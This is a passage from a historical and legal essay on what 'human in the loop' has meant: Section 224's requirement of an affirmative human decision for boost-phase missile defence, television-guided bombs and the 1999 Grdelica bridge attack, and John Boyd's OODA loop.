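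The report gives some idea of what the man would do. Satellites would send details of a launch to a command centre, where staff would assess the threat. The commander would choose rules of engagement and "seek employment authority", or permission to use the weapons. Computers spread across the system, called "battle managers", would then select the targets.

In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, the decision to begin firing would be at about level 5, because the system would wait for approval. The choice of each target would be at level 7 or above, because the computers would act without approval. "Man in the loop" was a fair description of the first decision, but it could easily have led members of Congress to think that somebody would approve each shot. The report also did not say how much time the commander would have to get permission, or what would happen if permission did not come.

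### Section 224

By then, Congress had already set its own rule in Section 224 of Public Law 100-180, the defence authorisation act of 4 December 1987. The section applies to command and control systems for defence against ballistic missiles in the boost phase and the post-boost phase, when the missile's upper section releases its warheads. As reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2014), it bars federal agencies from planning, funding or otherwise supporting the development of such a system if it would allow the defence to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

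Section 224 requires an affirmative human decision but does not mention a loop. The word "affirmative" rules out a defence that fires unless somebody objects. In terms of the later weapon categories, a boost-phase defence must have a human in the loop, not merely on it. The requirement covers "damaging or lethal" fire, so it applies to an interceptor that hits a missile, even though the hit may well kill nobody.

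The section is narrow in other respects. It restricts what agencies may develop but does not directly instruct commanders in battle. It does not cover the later phases of a missile's flight, when there is more time to decide. It sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require the person to have any particular information, so an officer who pressed a button whenever a light came on would arguably satisfy it.

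The law also doesn't specify which level of authority is "appropriate". It could be the president, a general or the officer on duty, though the short time available makes the officer on duty most likely. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons that Carter signed in 2012 as deputy defence secretary, leaves a similar gap by calling for "appropriate levels" of human judgement.

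### Would approval in advance be enough?

If a president approves the four-missile rule on Monday and the Soviet Union launches four missiles on Thursday, the computers fire at once. This raises the question of whether there has been an affirmative human decision.

The president's advance approval arguably meets the requirement for a human decision. The president has sufficient authority, the approval was explicit, and section 224 does not say how soon before firing a person must decide. Air Marshal Hill's 1944 order to the coastal guns was also permission given in advance.

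On the other hand, nobody made a decision on Thursday. A computer counted the launches, found that they met the condition and started firing, which is hard to distinguish from a computer initiating fire. If Monday's approval is enough, then so is a decision to switch on a fully automatic defence and leave it running for ten years. Somebody always decides to switch a weapon on, so under this reading the section would prohibit almost nothing. Courts generally try to avoid readings that leave a law with no effect.

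This second argument works well against permanent approval but less well against temporary approval. A president who received intelligence of a coming attack and released the weapons for one hour would be deciding about a particular situation. A law that allowed this but forbade standing orders would still restrict designers considerably. The verb "initiate" also suggests that one decision can start a whole engagement, after which computers may choose the targets. The section therefore probably forbids an open-ended standing order and may well permit a short release in a crisis, but its wording does not define the boundary between them.

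Putting the system on alert would probably not count as a decision to fire. The Office of Technology Assessment listed alert and weapons release as separate decisions, and a president might raise the alert level to avoid having to fire.

### Where the section came from, and whether it still applies

The U.S. Congress placed section 224, headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making", in a group of provisions on SDI. It comes between a limit on transferring SDI technology to the Soviet Union and a provision on testing anti-ballistic missile systems. Testing was the more contentious subject. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* on the Senate's version of the bill, the White House threatened a veto if the bill wrote into law a strict interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which would have limited tests of space-based systems.

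Section 224 appears to be still in force, although SDI has ended. It has no expiry date, and only its heading mentions SDI. The August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code marks other old missile-defence provisions as repealed, but not this one. A later copy of the same notes, under the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, includes repeals from December 2025 but none for section 224. The August edition does say that the section "prohibited" certain funding, and the past tense could suggest that it has lapsed, but that wording comes from an editor's summary.

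Section 226 of the same act barred the deployment of an anti-ballistic missile system without specific legal authority. Congress expressly repealed it in 1996 but did not repeal section 224. The repeal suggests that Congress did not think these provisions had lapsed with the two-year authorisation act, although someone could argue that section 224 did.

The question became practical again in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence that he later called Golden Dome. According to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), the order called for large numbers of space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept". Defense Daily reports that 12 companies won $3.2 billion in contracts for prototypes, and that Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force running the work, aims to demonstrate the interceptors by 2028. The government has not yet decided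 whether to produce them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the decision will depend on whether the prototypes work and are affordable in large numbers.

The time limit for a decision is no easier to meet than it was in the 1980s. *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for a 2026 physics meeting, considers a defence that allows 30 seconds to assess the situation and fires one interceptor at each missile. Protecting the continental United States against a single solid-fuelled missile would take 4,000 interceptors in orbit, and against ten at once, 40,000. Allowing more than 30 seconds would require substantially more interceptors, and allowing less would raise the risk of firing by mistake.

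Some contractors would prefer to change the person's role. At a missile-defence symposium in August 2025, Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, which holds one of the prototype contracts, described AI-assisted fire control as moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" (Defense One, 2025). He still wanted people to oversee firing, and he may have been thinking mainly of tracking and sorting targets. But if he meant that boost-phase interceptors would fire unless somebody stopped them, section 224 appears to forbid any federal agency from paying for such a system.

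Newer proposals sometimes exempt the weapons that Congress had in mind in 1987. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The minimum would not apply to "time-critical defensive systems", and boost-phase defences are among the most time-critical weapons. Section 224, by contrast, requires a human decision for these defences but does not specify how long the person should have to make it.

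### Being told and being in control

The Iran-Contra affair made "in the loop" familiar to many Americans as an everyday expression. Dictionaries date the expression to the 1970s and define it roughly as being informed and consulted. Officials in the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon, and had passed some of the proceeds to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In August 1987, four months before section 224 became law, Vice-President George Bush told the *Washington Post* that he had not been in the loop.

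Bush meant that he had missed the important arguments, especially the objections of the secretaries of state and defence. In 1992 prosecutors released a note by Caspar Weinberger, the former defence secretary, that cast doubt on this. It listed Bush among those who had favoured the sales at a meeting in January 1986. Being in this loop would have kept Bush informed and given him a chance to object, but only the president could approve or block the sales.

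Similarly, if interceptors fire automatically and an officer telephones the president ten seconds later, the president is in the loop in the everyday sense, but nobody has made the decision that section 224 requires. Conversely, an officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on may satisfy section 224 but is out of the loop in Bush's sense, because the officer knows nothing about what the satellites saw or why the light came on.

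In 1988, a member of Congress could have taken the promise of "positive man-in-the-loop command and control" to mean that a commander would receive reports, give permission, or both. The word "control" suggested permission, but much of the report's detail was about the flow of information to the command centre.

Legislators still use the phrase this loosely. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes "the loop" as a general term for a decision-making process and cites Representative Bill Foster, who in 2024 wanted decisions about AI to involve "a very strong human in the loop". His phrase could mean a person who must approve an action, one who can stop it, or one who is only informed of it.

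## Television-guided bombs and the Grdelica bridge attack

When officials promised Congress "positive man-in-the-loop command and control" in 1988, they were describing who would decide to fire. Weapon makers were already using almost the same term for steering a weapon after its release. In the January 1985 issue of Air Force Magazine, the makers of the GBU-15, a glide bomb with a camera in its nose, advertised its "man-in-loop" accuracy but made no promise about how carefully anyone would decide to attack. They meant that a crew member could watch the bomb's pictures and steer it after release, which would help it hit what the crew had aimed at without the aircraft having to fly to the target.

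### Locking on before release and after it

The earlier Walleye bomb shows what the GBU-15 added. The US Navy began developing this unpowered, television-guided bomb at China Lake, California, in 1963 (Parsch, *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye*, 2002). According to HistoryNet, the pilot released the bomb once the picture was sharp enough for the guidance system to stay on the target. The bomb then corrected its own path whenever the target drifted from the right place in its picture, which made it a feedback loop with no person in it. The pilot could fly away at once, but could not redirect the bomb if something changed. Later versions of Walleye had a radio link that let the pilot alter the course after release.

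The designers of another weapon, the Condor missile, planned from the start for an operator to choose the target after launch. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an aircraft launched Condor from up to 110 kilometres away, and the missile sent the operator a television picture when it neared the target's expected position. The operator then had to find the target before the missile reached the ground.

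Thompson (1967), in *Study Plan for an Investigation of Target Acquisition*, a US Naval Research Laboratory report, planned an experiment to test whether people could do this. The operator sat in a mock cockpit and used a joystick to bring a target in an aerial photograph under a cursor, while a zoom lens imitated the missile's approach. To sort the targets by difficulty, four operators first tried 83 from a simulated height of 30,000 feet, with the missile travelling at 600 feet per second. A missile falling straight down at that speed takes 50 seconds to land. Thompson classed targets as easy if operators took up to 18 seconds to identify them, and as hard if they took 26 seconds or more, which is over half the fall. For the main experiment, he planned to give the operators maps or marked photographs beforehand, so they would be looking for something they knew was there. This is presumably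 easier than noticing something unexpected.

Thompson called this kind of missile "command guided". The arrangement is therefore older than the 1985 advertisement, though the name may not be.

### "Man in the loop" as a line in a specification

The GBU-15 could work in either way. The U.S. Air Force's *GBU-15 Guided Bomb Unit*, an official fact sheet, dates the start of development to 1974 and the end of the television version's operational tests to November 1983. The crew had three options:

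| Method | When the crew picks the aim point | What corrects the bomb's path | What the crew can change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on before release | Before release | The bomb | Nothing, once the aircraft has left |
| Lock on after release | During the flight, from the bomb's pictures | The operator, then the bomb | The aim point, while time and the radio link last |
| Steer by hand | Throughout the flight | The operator | The aim point, while time and the radio link last |

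With the second or third method, the bomb sends its pictures by radio to a screen in the aircraft. If the bomb is heading to one side of the target, the operator sends a correction. The bomb's autopilot turns this into movements of the flaps on its wings, and the next pictures show the result. The operator's job is much the same as that of Elkind's subjects, who kept a circle on a dot. Any delay in the radio link limits how strongly the operator can correct without overshooting.

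The fact sheet calls this a "man-in-the-loop link" and lists it under "Guidance System". The AGM-130, a GBU-15 with a rocket motor for extra range, entered service in 1994. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-130 Missile* describes the weapon's guidance as both "man-in-the-loop", with a television or infrared camera, and "autonomous", with satellite and inertial navigation.

Neither term specifies who authorises the attack. A pilot who locks a bomb onto a bridge and releases it has decided to attack the bridge, just as much as an operator who steers the bomb to it. Both are using a human-in-the-loop weapon under Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, because neither bomb attacks without a human command. The fact sheets, however, describe only the operator who steers the bomb as being in the loop.

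The two meanings became more distinct with SLAM-ER, a long-range missile that entered US Navy service in 2000. The U.S. Navy's *SLAM-ER Missile* advertises "Man-In-The-Loop (MITL) control" through a radio link. Henry (2005), a Navy test pilot who worked on the missile, explains in the thesis *The Role Of Simulation In The Test And Evaluation* that one aircraft could launch it and another could control it. The person in the guidance loop might therefore not be the person who released the weapon.

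An upgrade also let the missile compare its infrared pictures with a stored satellite image of the target. If the pilot did not take control and the match was good enough, the missile's computer could aim at the target by itself. Henry's title calls the missile a "man in the loop weapon system", but once somebody had authorised the attack by launching it, the attack could go ahead even if the pilot did nothing during the last part of the flight.

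Even a pilot who did take control had little time. In a test reported by FlightGlobal, the controlling aircraft was 150 kilometres away when the pilot picked an aim point, and the seeker locked on when the missile was 11 kilometres from the target. At 250 metres per second, the missile would have hit 44 seconds later. Henry also reports that poor infrared pictures made pilots identify targets late. In a study of how the US Air Force could attack moving targets, Kosan judged that existing guided weapons, including those with a man in the loop, had limited "collateral reduction" capabilities.

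### The attack on the bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A passenger train from Belgrade was crossing it, and both of the aircraft's bombs hit the train. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, put the death toll at ten or more. Human Rights Watch's *Incidents Involving Civilian Deaths in Operation Allied Force* gives 20, including five people whose remains were unidentified and three who were missing.

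The committee was probably wrong to describe the bombs as laser-guided. Human Rights Watch identified the weapon as an AGM-130 from an F-15E, and John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, spoke of "electro-optically guided bombs". NATO's film of the attack came from cameras in the weapons.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described the attack at a press conference the next day. According to Clark, the pilot had launched the weapon from many miles away and could not see the bridge directly. He was watching a screen about five inches across and concentrating on his aim point when, "with less than a second to go", he saw something move, which was the train. Clark said the pilot could not "dump" the bomb because it was locked onto its target.

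The lock cannot be the whole explanation, because an operator can still adjust an AGM-130's aim by hand after it has locked on, according to the Air Force's fact sheet. But if the pilot really had less than a second, there was probably too little time to send a new command, whether or not the weapon would have accepted one.

### How many seconds

Clark illustrated his account with the film, in which the train appears very suddenly. Months later, the German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that NATO had shown it at three times normal speed. According to CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?*, NATO blamed a software error and the Pentagon denied that anyone had deliberately sped up the film. But NATO had discovered the mistake in October 1999 and left the fast version on its website. The US Air Force saw "no reason" to announce the error.

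Jungle World, a German weekly, pointed out that the train in the film would have been travelling at about 300 kilometres per hour. A third of that speed, 100 kilometres per hour or about 28 metres per second, is much more believable.

Clark had talked to the team at Aviano, the Italian air base involved in the operation, and his figure of one second may have come from them rather than from the film. Correcting the film therefore does not simply turn his one second into three. But the film had made his account look far more convincing than it should have.

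Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the attack, argued that the operator had considerably more time than NATO claimed and had deliberately aimed at the train. The tribunal's committee replied that even on Wenz's estimate the operator probably had less than seven or eight seconds. At 28 metres per second, a train seven seconds from the point of impact is nearly 200 metres away. Wenz put the bridge's length at 50 metres, so the train would have been well short of the bridge.

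Some rough arithmetic shows why the difference between one second and seven matters. Suppose the weapon could accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about 1 G. In *t* seconds, it could move its point of impact by

distance = ½ × 10 × t²

With one second left, the operator could have moved the impact by 5 metres, which would not have saved the train. With seven seconds, an operator who took four to notice the train, recognise it and choose somewhere else to aim could have moved the impact by 45 metres in the remaining three. An AGM-130 may turn better or worse than this, and the explosion might still have killed people on the train. But a very quick operator might have made a difference with seven seconds, though not with one.

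The committee also studied frames from the film. The crosshairs stayed on the bridge, apart from a drop of a couple of feet near the end, and the train came into view only after the bomb was in flight. This is good evidence that the operator was aiming at the bridge and not the train, but weaker evidence that nobody could have steered the bomb away.

The committee was less persuasive about who steered the bombs. Wenz said that the aircraft had a crew of two and that a weapon systems officer, not the pilot, controlled the bombs. The committee thought this irrelevant because either person would probably have been doing several things at once, including helping to keep the aircraft flying and safe. But an F-15E has a second seat largely so that one person can fly while the other handles the weapons. According to a photo caption in Tirpak's (2000) account of the Balkan campaign, the F-15E's "backseater"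 controls the AGM-130's flight path. The weapon systems officer should therefore have had fewer distractions than the lone pilot in Clark's story.

Concentration may have been as much of a problem as distraction. Clark told reporters to look hard at the aim point if they wanted to understand how the pilot had failed to notice the train. The guidance error was the distance between the crosshairs and a chosen spot on the bridge. An operator who wanted to keep that error small had to watch that spot, and an approaching train did not change the error. The operator was as fully inside the loop as any wartime gunner tracking an aircraft, and could correct the weapon's path until just before it hit. But the loop was designed only to correct the aim, and the operator had at most a few seconds to realize that the bridge should no longer be hit.

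### The second bomb

The crew had longer to think before the second bomb, which *Jungle World* reports hit a few minutes after the first. By Clark's account, the pilot knew he had struck the train, saw that the bridge was still standing, and believed he still had to complete his mission. He circled back and aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached. The train had slid forward after the first explosion, and the second bomb hit it too.

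A senior air commander told reporters that the pilot would have been under orders to attack the bridge twice, according to The Independent's *Pilot bombed train twice, says Nato*. This may explain why he went back, but orders to destroy a bridge do not necessarily cover a bridge with a burning passenger train on it. Smoke made the train hard to see in the last moments of the bomb's flight, but that is also a weak excuse, because the pilot already knew the train was there and could have waited or asked for instructions before launching the second bomb. A better camera or a faster radio link would have helped with the first bomb, but the important decision about the second was whether to launch it, and the pilot made that decision before there was a guidance loop.

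Amnesty International concluded that the attack appeared to have broken Article 57 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they can expect it to cause excessive civilian deaths. The United States had not ratified the protocol.

The tribunal's committee found that the bridge was a legitimate military target and that nobody had deliberately attacked the train. It found too little evidence to justify investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the pilot or weapon systems officer had been reckless in dropping the second, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate it. They also found no grounds for investigating the commanders. The committee worked entirely from documents, and NATO sent only a general reply to its questions. Without an investigation, the tribunal never established what the crew had seen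 and discussed in the minutes between the two bombs.

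## John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, built a theory of conflict on four steps, which he called observation, orientation, decision and action and which are better known as the OODA loop. The crew that bombed the train at Grdelica went through much the same steps. After the first bomb hit, they saw the result, took stock, decided to attack again and released the second bomb.

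The engineers' loops usually joined one person to one machine, but in Boyd's theory two opposing pilots or armies each go through their own cycle while trying to disrupt the other's.

Boyd flew F-86 Sabres at the end of the Korean War, taught at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School and later influenced the design of the F-15 and F-16. Hankins (2018) points out that he never shot down an aircraft or fired his gun in combat, although press outlets have called him an ace. He published almost nothing and set out his ideas in briefings instead. He gave these more than 1,500 times and kept revising them, so it is often hard to say what he thought at a particular date.

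### Fast transients

Shortly after Boyd retired, NASA gave him a small contract. According to *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life* (Richards, 2013), Boyd was to explain why simulations with real pilots gave different results from mock air combat. This work led to a 24-slide briefing, *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (Boyd, 1976).

Boyd was also trying to explain the result of a 1974 competition between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, for an Air Force contract. He had helped develop a method of comparing fighters by their energy, meaning how well they could climb, speed up and keep turning. The method predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily. Boyd concluded that the YF-16 won because it could switch between manoeuvres faster.

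Boyd called these quick switches "fast transients". *Fast transients?* (2010), a post on Slightly East of New, Chet Richards's website about Boyd's work, explains that Boyd meant the ability to shed and regain energy faster than an opponent while also turning more tightly. Until the late 1960s, designers had concentrated on gaining energy. But a pilot with an enemy close behind may want to lose speed suddenly, so that the enemy shoots past, and then regain it before the enemy can turn round.

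On the next slides, Boyd extended the idea from dogfights to war in general. A side that acts at a faster tempo than its enemy, or "inside" the enemy's time scale, becomes hard to predict and confuses the enemy. He concluded on the last slide: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

Boyd was generalizing a long way from a fly-off between two aircraft. He supported the generalization with Gödel's proof that some true statements in arithmetic can't be proved within a given formal system, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in an isolated system tends to grow. He took them together to mean that nobody can understand a system from inside it, and that trying leads to confusion.

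Critics have called this an argument by analogy, or even pseudoscience. In his introduction to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), an edition of Boyd's lectures, the retired Dutch air commodore Frans Osinga replies that distinguished scientists and economists also carried ideas from one field to another. This is a weak defence, because their example doesn't show that Boyd's borrowings were sound. A general who receives no news will make mistakes because the battle has moved on, which can be explained without Gödel. The claim about tempo needs evidence from combat.

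### Getting inside the enemy's cycle

Boyd looked for evidence in military history, and his briefing "Patterns of Conflict" runs from Sun Tzu to modern guerrillas. He finished a first draft in 1977, and by December 1986 it had 185 slides, according to a table of his briefings in Slightly East of New (2017). Boyd argued that guerrillas and German blitzkrieg commanders had succeeded in similar ways, by avoiding set-piece battles, slipping through weak points and cutting the connections that held the enemy together.

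The cycle seems to have had only three steps at first. In a 1978 version of the briefing, Boyd spoke of an "observation-decision-action loop", and the journalist James Fallows used nearly the same words in a 1979 article on American defence that drew on Boyd's ideas. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* dates Boyd's phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest. That may be right, but the 1978 wording suggests that orientation, which Boyd later thought the most important step, was not yet firmly part of the cycle.

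Speed was only part of what Boyd recommended in the finished briefing. At the tactical level, he wanted soldiers to go through the cycle "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". At higher levels, he wanted a mismatch between the events the enemy saw and those the enemy had to deal with. Suppose an army sends a noisy column north and its main force quietly south. The enemy commander sees the column and moves the reserves north. By the time reports arrive from the south, the reserves are a day's march away, and the commander no longer knows which reports to trust.

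J. P. Storr, a British Army officer, objected that real armies have no OODA loop, because people at many levels make decisions at once. Osinga answers this convincingly from Boyd's slides. Boyd expected each level to have its own cycle, and larger units to take longer because they have more to observe and control. A platoon might take minutes and a division hours. He wanted the faster cycles to fit within the slower ones, so that the whole force kept working towards the same end.

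### The F-86 and the MiG-15

Boyd's most prominent example in 1978 was the air war over Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb and accelerate better than the American F-86 and fly higher. Yet the US Air Force believed that its F-86s had shot down 10 MiGs for every F-86 lost, and Boyd put the figure at about 11.

He explained this with two features of the F-86. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, which sped up observation and orientation. Its hydraulic controls, which he compared to power steering in a car, let the pilot turn a decision into a manoeuvre more quickly. In Boyd's account, F-86 pilots therefore completed the cycle faster, and MiG pilots fell further behind until they could no longer cope.

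Stephen Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, shows that the ten-to-one figure is very doubtful. He collects later estimates by Walter Kross, a US Air Force officer, and by the historians Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy, Warren Thompson and Thomas Cleaver:

| Estimate | MiG-15s lost for each F-86 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, after the war | 10 |
| Kross, up to December 1952 | 4.9 |
| Kross, last six months of the war | 20 |
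| Werrell, whole war | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson, whole war | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson, against two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson, against all other MiG-15s | 9.1 |
| Cleaver, whole war | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The estimates differ partly because the Air Force counted generously. According to Cleaver, it did not count an F-86 as a combat loss if the plane got home but never flew again. By 1952, the Air Force also accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if nobody had seen the MiG crash, explode or lose its pilot. The lowest estimates may be wrong too, but they leave little reason to treat the ten-to-one ratio as a fact that needs a special explanation.

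Dildy and Thompson's figures, split by opponent, are particularly hard to reconcile with Boyd's explanation. The F-86 had a bubble canopy against every opponent, but its pilots did more than six times better against ordinary opponents than against the two elite divisions. This suggests that the gap reflects the skill of the MiG pilots. The later F-86E and F-86F had more responsive controls than the F-86A, which may account for part of the gap. But the Soviet Union also replaced the elite divisions with inexperienced ones in early 1952, and the number of F-86s rose sharply towards the end of the war.

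Some MiG losses had little to do with dogfighting. The Russian historian Igor Seidov found that, between January and August 1952, two of the replacement divisions suffered almost half their losses during take-off or landing, when American pilots could ambush them. The MiG-15 could also become unstable at very high speed, flip over and spin. A 1955 study noted that the Air Force had credited many kills to F-86 pilots who never opened fire, and Robinson thinks this instability probably explains many of those kills. Boyd's supporters could argue that some of these MiG pilots lost control because an F-86 pilot had disoriented them, and it would be hard to tell the two causes apart now.

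They could also argue that skill is part of the cycle, since Boyd later listed previous experience as part of orientation. That would fit the evidence, but if a victory can be attributed to a faster or better cycle whether it comes from the canopy, the controls or the training, it is hard to see what result in Korea could have counted against the theory.

When a critic at the US Army's staff college wrote in the early 1980s that the theory came from Korea, Boyd noted that it came from the YF-16 and YF-17 tests, not from Korea. The theory could therefore be right even if its Korean example was wrong. But the example did a lot to persuade people. The strategist Colin Gray, for instance, cited the ten-to-one ratio when he endorsed the OODA loop as a contribution to strategic theory.

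### Five moves against four

Simple arithmetic shows why a faster cycle seems so attractive. Suppose pilot A takes 4 seconds to go through the cycle and pilot B takes 5. Each looks at the other only at the start of a cycle and acts at the end of it. In 20 seconds:

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts after | 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 s | 5, 10, 15 and 20 s |
| Number of actions | 5 | 4 |
| Actions based on an out-of-date picture | 3 | 4 |

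A pilot's picture is out of date if the other pilot has acted since the last look. B looks at 0 seconds and acts at 5, but A has already acted at 4, and the same thing happens in each of B's cycles. A acts on an out-of-date picture less often, in three cycles out of five, because B's actions at 5, 10 and 15 seconds fall in the middle of A's cycles.

This advantage is much smaller than people tend to imagine when they talk about getting inside the enemy's loop. The military historian Martin van Creveld compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two by the opponent. To make two moves for each of B's, A would have to cut its cycle to 2.5 seconds.

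The arithmetic also treats all actions as equally good. If A's faster decisions are right 60 per cent of the time and B's are right 90 per cent of the time, A can expect 3 good actions in 20 seconds and B can expect 3.6. A would have to be right at least 72 per cent of the time to match B. A side that gains speed by skimping on orientation can easily end up with fewer good actions than its slower opponent.

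Deception can turn speed into a weakness. If B pretends to turn left, A will respond to the feint sooner than a slower pilot would, and so may be out of position when B turns right. Osinga points out that a side's tempo is a pattern the enemy can learn, and Boyd wanted the tempo to vary.

The table also assumes that both pilots know they are in a fight and start at the same moment. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot with 352 official victories in the Second World War, tried to attack before his opponents knew they were in a fight. Robinson recounts in a companion article that Hartmann had his own four steps well before Boyd: see, decide, attack and break away. If Hartmann thought he could not surprise an enemy, he left, which he called taking a "coffee break". If an opponent never saw him coming, how fast that opponent could have gone through the cycle made no difference.

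### Orientation and the full diagram

Boyd said more in his later briefings about how people come to understand a situation. In "Organic Design for Command and Control", which he finished in 1987, he called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main point of effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act.

Boyd did not draw the cycle until the 1990s. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards remembers receiving a pencil draft in the post in early 1995, with a request to turn it into a computer graphic. He and Boyd mainly discussed which way the arrows inside the orientation box should point and whether they should be solid or dashed. The diagram appeared in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a briefing of only a few slides.

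The labels in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a published collection of the briefings, give the four stages. A dogfight can illustrate them:

| Stage | What goes into it | What a pilot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of earlier decisions and actions | See the enemy's nose drop |
| Orientation | Cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis | Recognise the start of a dive, and remember that this type of aircraft turns badly at high speed |
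| Decision (hypothesis) | The pilot's understanding of the situation | Guess that turning inside the enemy will force a climb |
| Action (test) | The decision | Turn, and see whether the enemy climbs |

"Analysis and synthesis" means taking ideas apart and combining the pieces in a new way. In a 1989 lecture to Marine Corps officers, Boyd imagined one group of people who had only seen pyramids from the side and thought they were triangles, and another who had only seen them from above and thought they were squares. Each group would consider the other idiotic. Someone who could take both descriptions apart and recombine them would work out the real shape.

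Several paths in the diagram lead back to observation. The pilot's action changes the situation, which the pilot then observes. Feedback also runs directly from the action, because the pilot can feel whether the aircraft is turning properly before the enemy responds. Another path runs from the decision, because a pilot who has just decided to cut inside a turn starts to look for different things before acting.

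Two more arrows start at orientation, and Boyd labelled them "implicit guidance and control". One leads back to observation, because people notice what their experience has taught them to look for. The other leads straight to action, bypassing the decision stage. For example, a practised pilot who feels the aircraft begin to stall pushes the stick forward without considering alternatives. According to *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (Slightly East of New, 2012), Boyd advised using this implicit link as much as possible against a thinking opponent.

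An army can do something similar if its members trust one another and have trained together. Boyd admired the German army's idea of a mission, which he described as a contract. The superior sets the goal, and the subordinate chooses how to achieve it. The subordinate may object that the task is not feasible, but once they agree, he or she does not have to ask permission for each step. Units that understand each other in this way need fewer messages and so lose less time.

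Boyd came to think "command and control" was the wrong name for good leadership and suggested "appreciation and leadership" instead. Appreciation meant finding out what was happening without interfering with it.

Acting without an explicit decision has drawbacks. An article in Small Wars Journal warns that a repertoire of practised responses is efficient but predictable. Practised responses can also be wrong. Some of the airline pilots in the Johnsville centrifuge made involuntary movements and suspected that their training was to blame.

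Because of the implicit path, a person can be in Boyd's loop without being "in the loop" in the sense of approving an attack. A gunner who fires by reflex is fully inside Boyd's loop but makes no explicit decision at the moment of firing. Even the decision stage is about what to do, not who is entitled to allow it. The US Congress demanded an "affirmative human decision" before a boost-phase missile defence could fire, but an explicit decision is optional in Boyd's diagram.

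### Why the cycle is not a servomechanism

Like a servomechanism, Boyd's cycle uses the results of one action to guide the next. The most obvious difference is that a servomechanism has a fixed target, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. Boyd's diagram has no box for a target value and no step that subtracts one value from another. People in a fight do have aims, but those aims can change as their understanding of the situation changes.

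Boyd assumed that opponents will change their behavior when they notice that someone has found a pattern in it. The earlier loops did not include such an opponent. A thermostat has no opponent at all, and the pilots whom McRuer and Krendel studied adapted to a machine that did not adapt to them. Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor did have a human opponent, but it relied on that opponent continuing to fly much as in the past.

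The purposes also differ, because an engineer wants a loop to be stable and Boyd wanted to make the enemy's unstable. On one slide, he described the goal as making the enemy "over and under react". Control theory suggests one way this could happen. In Budd's shower equation, if somebody secretly doubles the length of the pipe, the same corrections that used to produce a comfortable shower can make the temperature swing more and more wildly. A commander whose reports suddenly take twice as long to arrive may overcorrect in a similar way. But a commander can also notice the delay and become more cautious, so the equation shows only that the effect is possible.

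Boyd took a good deal from Wiener's cybernetics. Osinga found Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* among Boyd's books and papers, along with self-help titles such as *Psycho-Cybernetics* and *Success Cybernetics*. He describes the 1995 diagram as a "double-loop cybernetic model". A person in a single loop corrects mistakes but keeps the same assumptions, while a double loop also lets the person correct the assumptions. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room at 70 degrees runs a single loop, and the owner adds a second by asking whether an empty house needs to be heated.

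Boyd also borrowed from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who distinguished open systems from closed ones. A living creature is an open system because it exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. Boyd added information to the list of things exchanged. He argued that an army cut off from the outside world would decay like any other closed system, so he wanted to keep his own side in contact with the world and isolate the enemy.

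A closed system is almost the opposite of a working closed loop, which needs a return path from the world. An army that jams enemy radios and captures enemy scouts opens the enemy's feedback loop, which pushes the enemy towards being a closed system. The enemy can still give orders but no longer learns what they achieve.

In a 2009 book on science and warfare, the political theorist Antoine Bousquet divided military thought into four periods by their scientific ideas: mechanistic, thermodynamic, cybernetic and "chaoplexic", his word for the sciences of chaos and complexity. He placed Boyd in the chaoplexic period. This fits Boyd's last briefings well, since he described the 1995 sketch in terms of self-organisation, emergence and natural selection. It is less apt for the origins of the idea, because Boyd first wrote about operating inside an enemy's time scale in 1976, before the popular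 books on chaos that he later read had appeared.

Osinga and Bousquet broadly agree, but Bousquet drew on Osinga's earlier study of Boyd, so their accounts are not independent. The evidence suggests that Boyd began with air combat, found that feedback described it well, and later used complexity theory to explain why no fixed set of feedback rules would be enough.

### Other engineers' cycles, and Brehmer's revision

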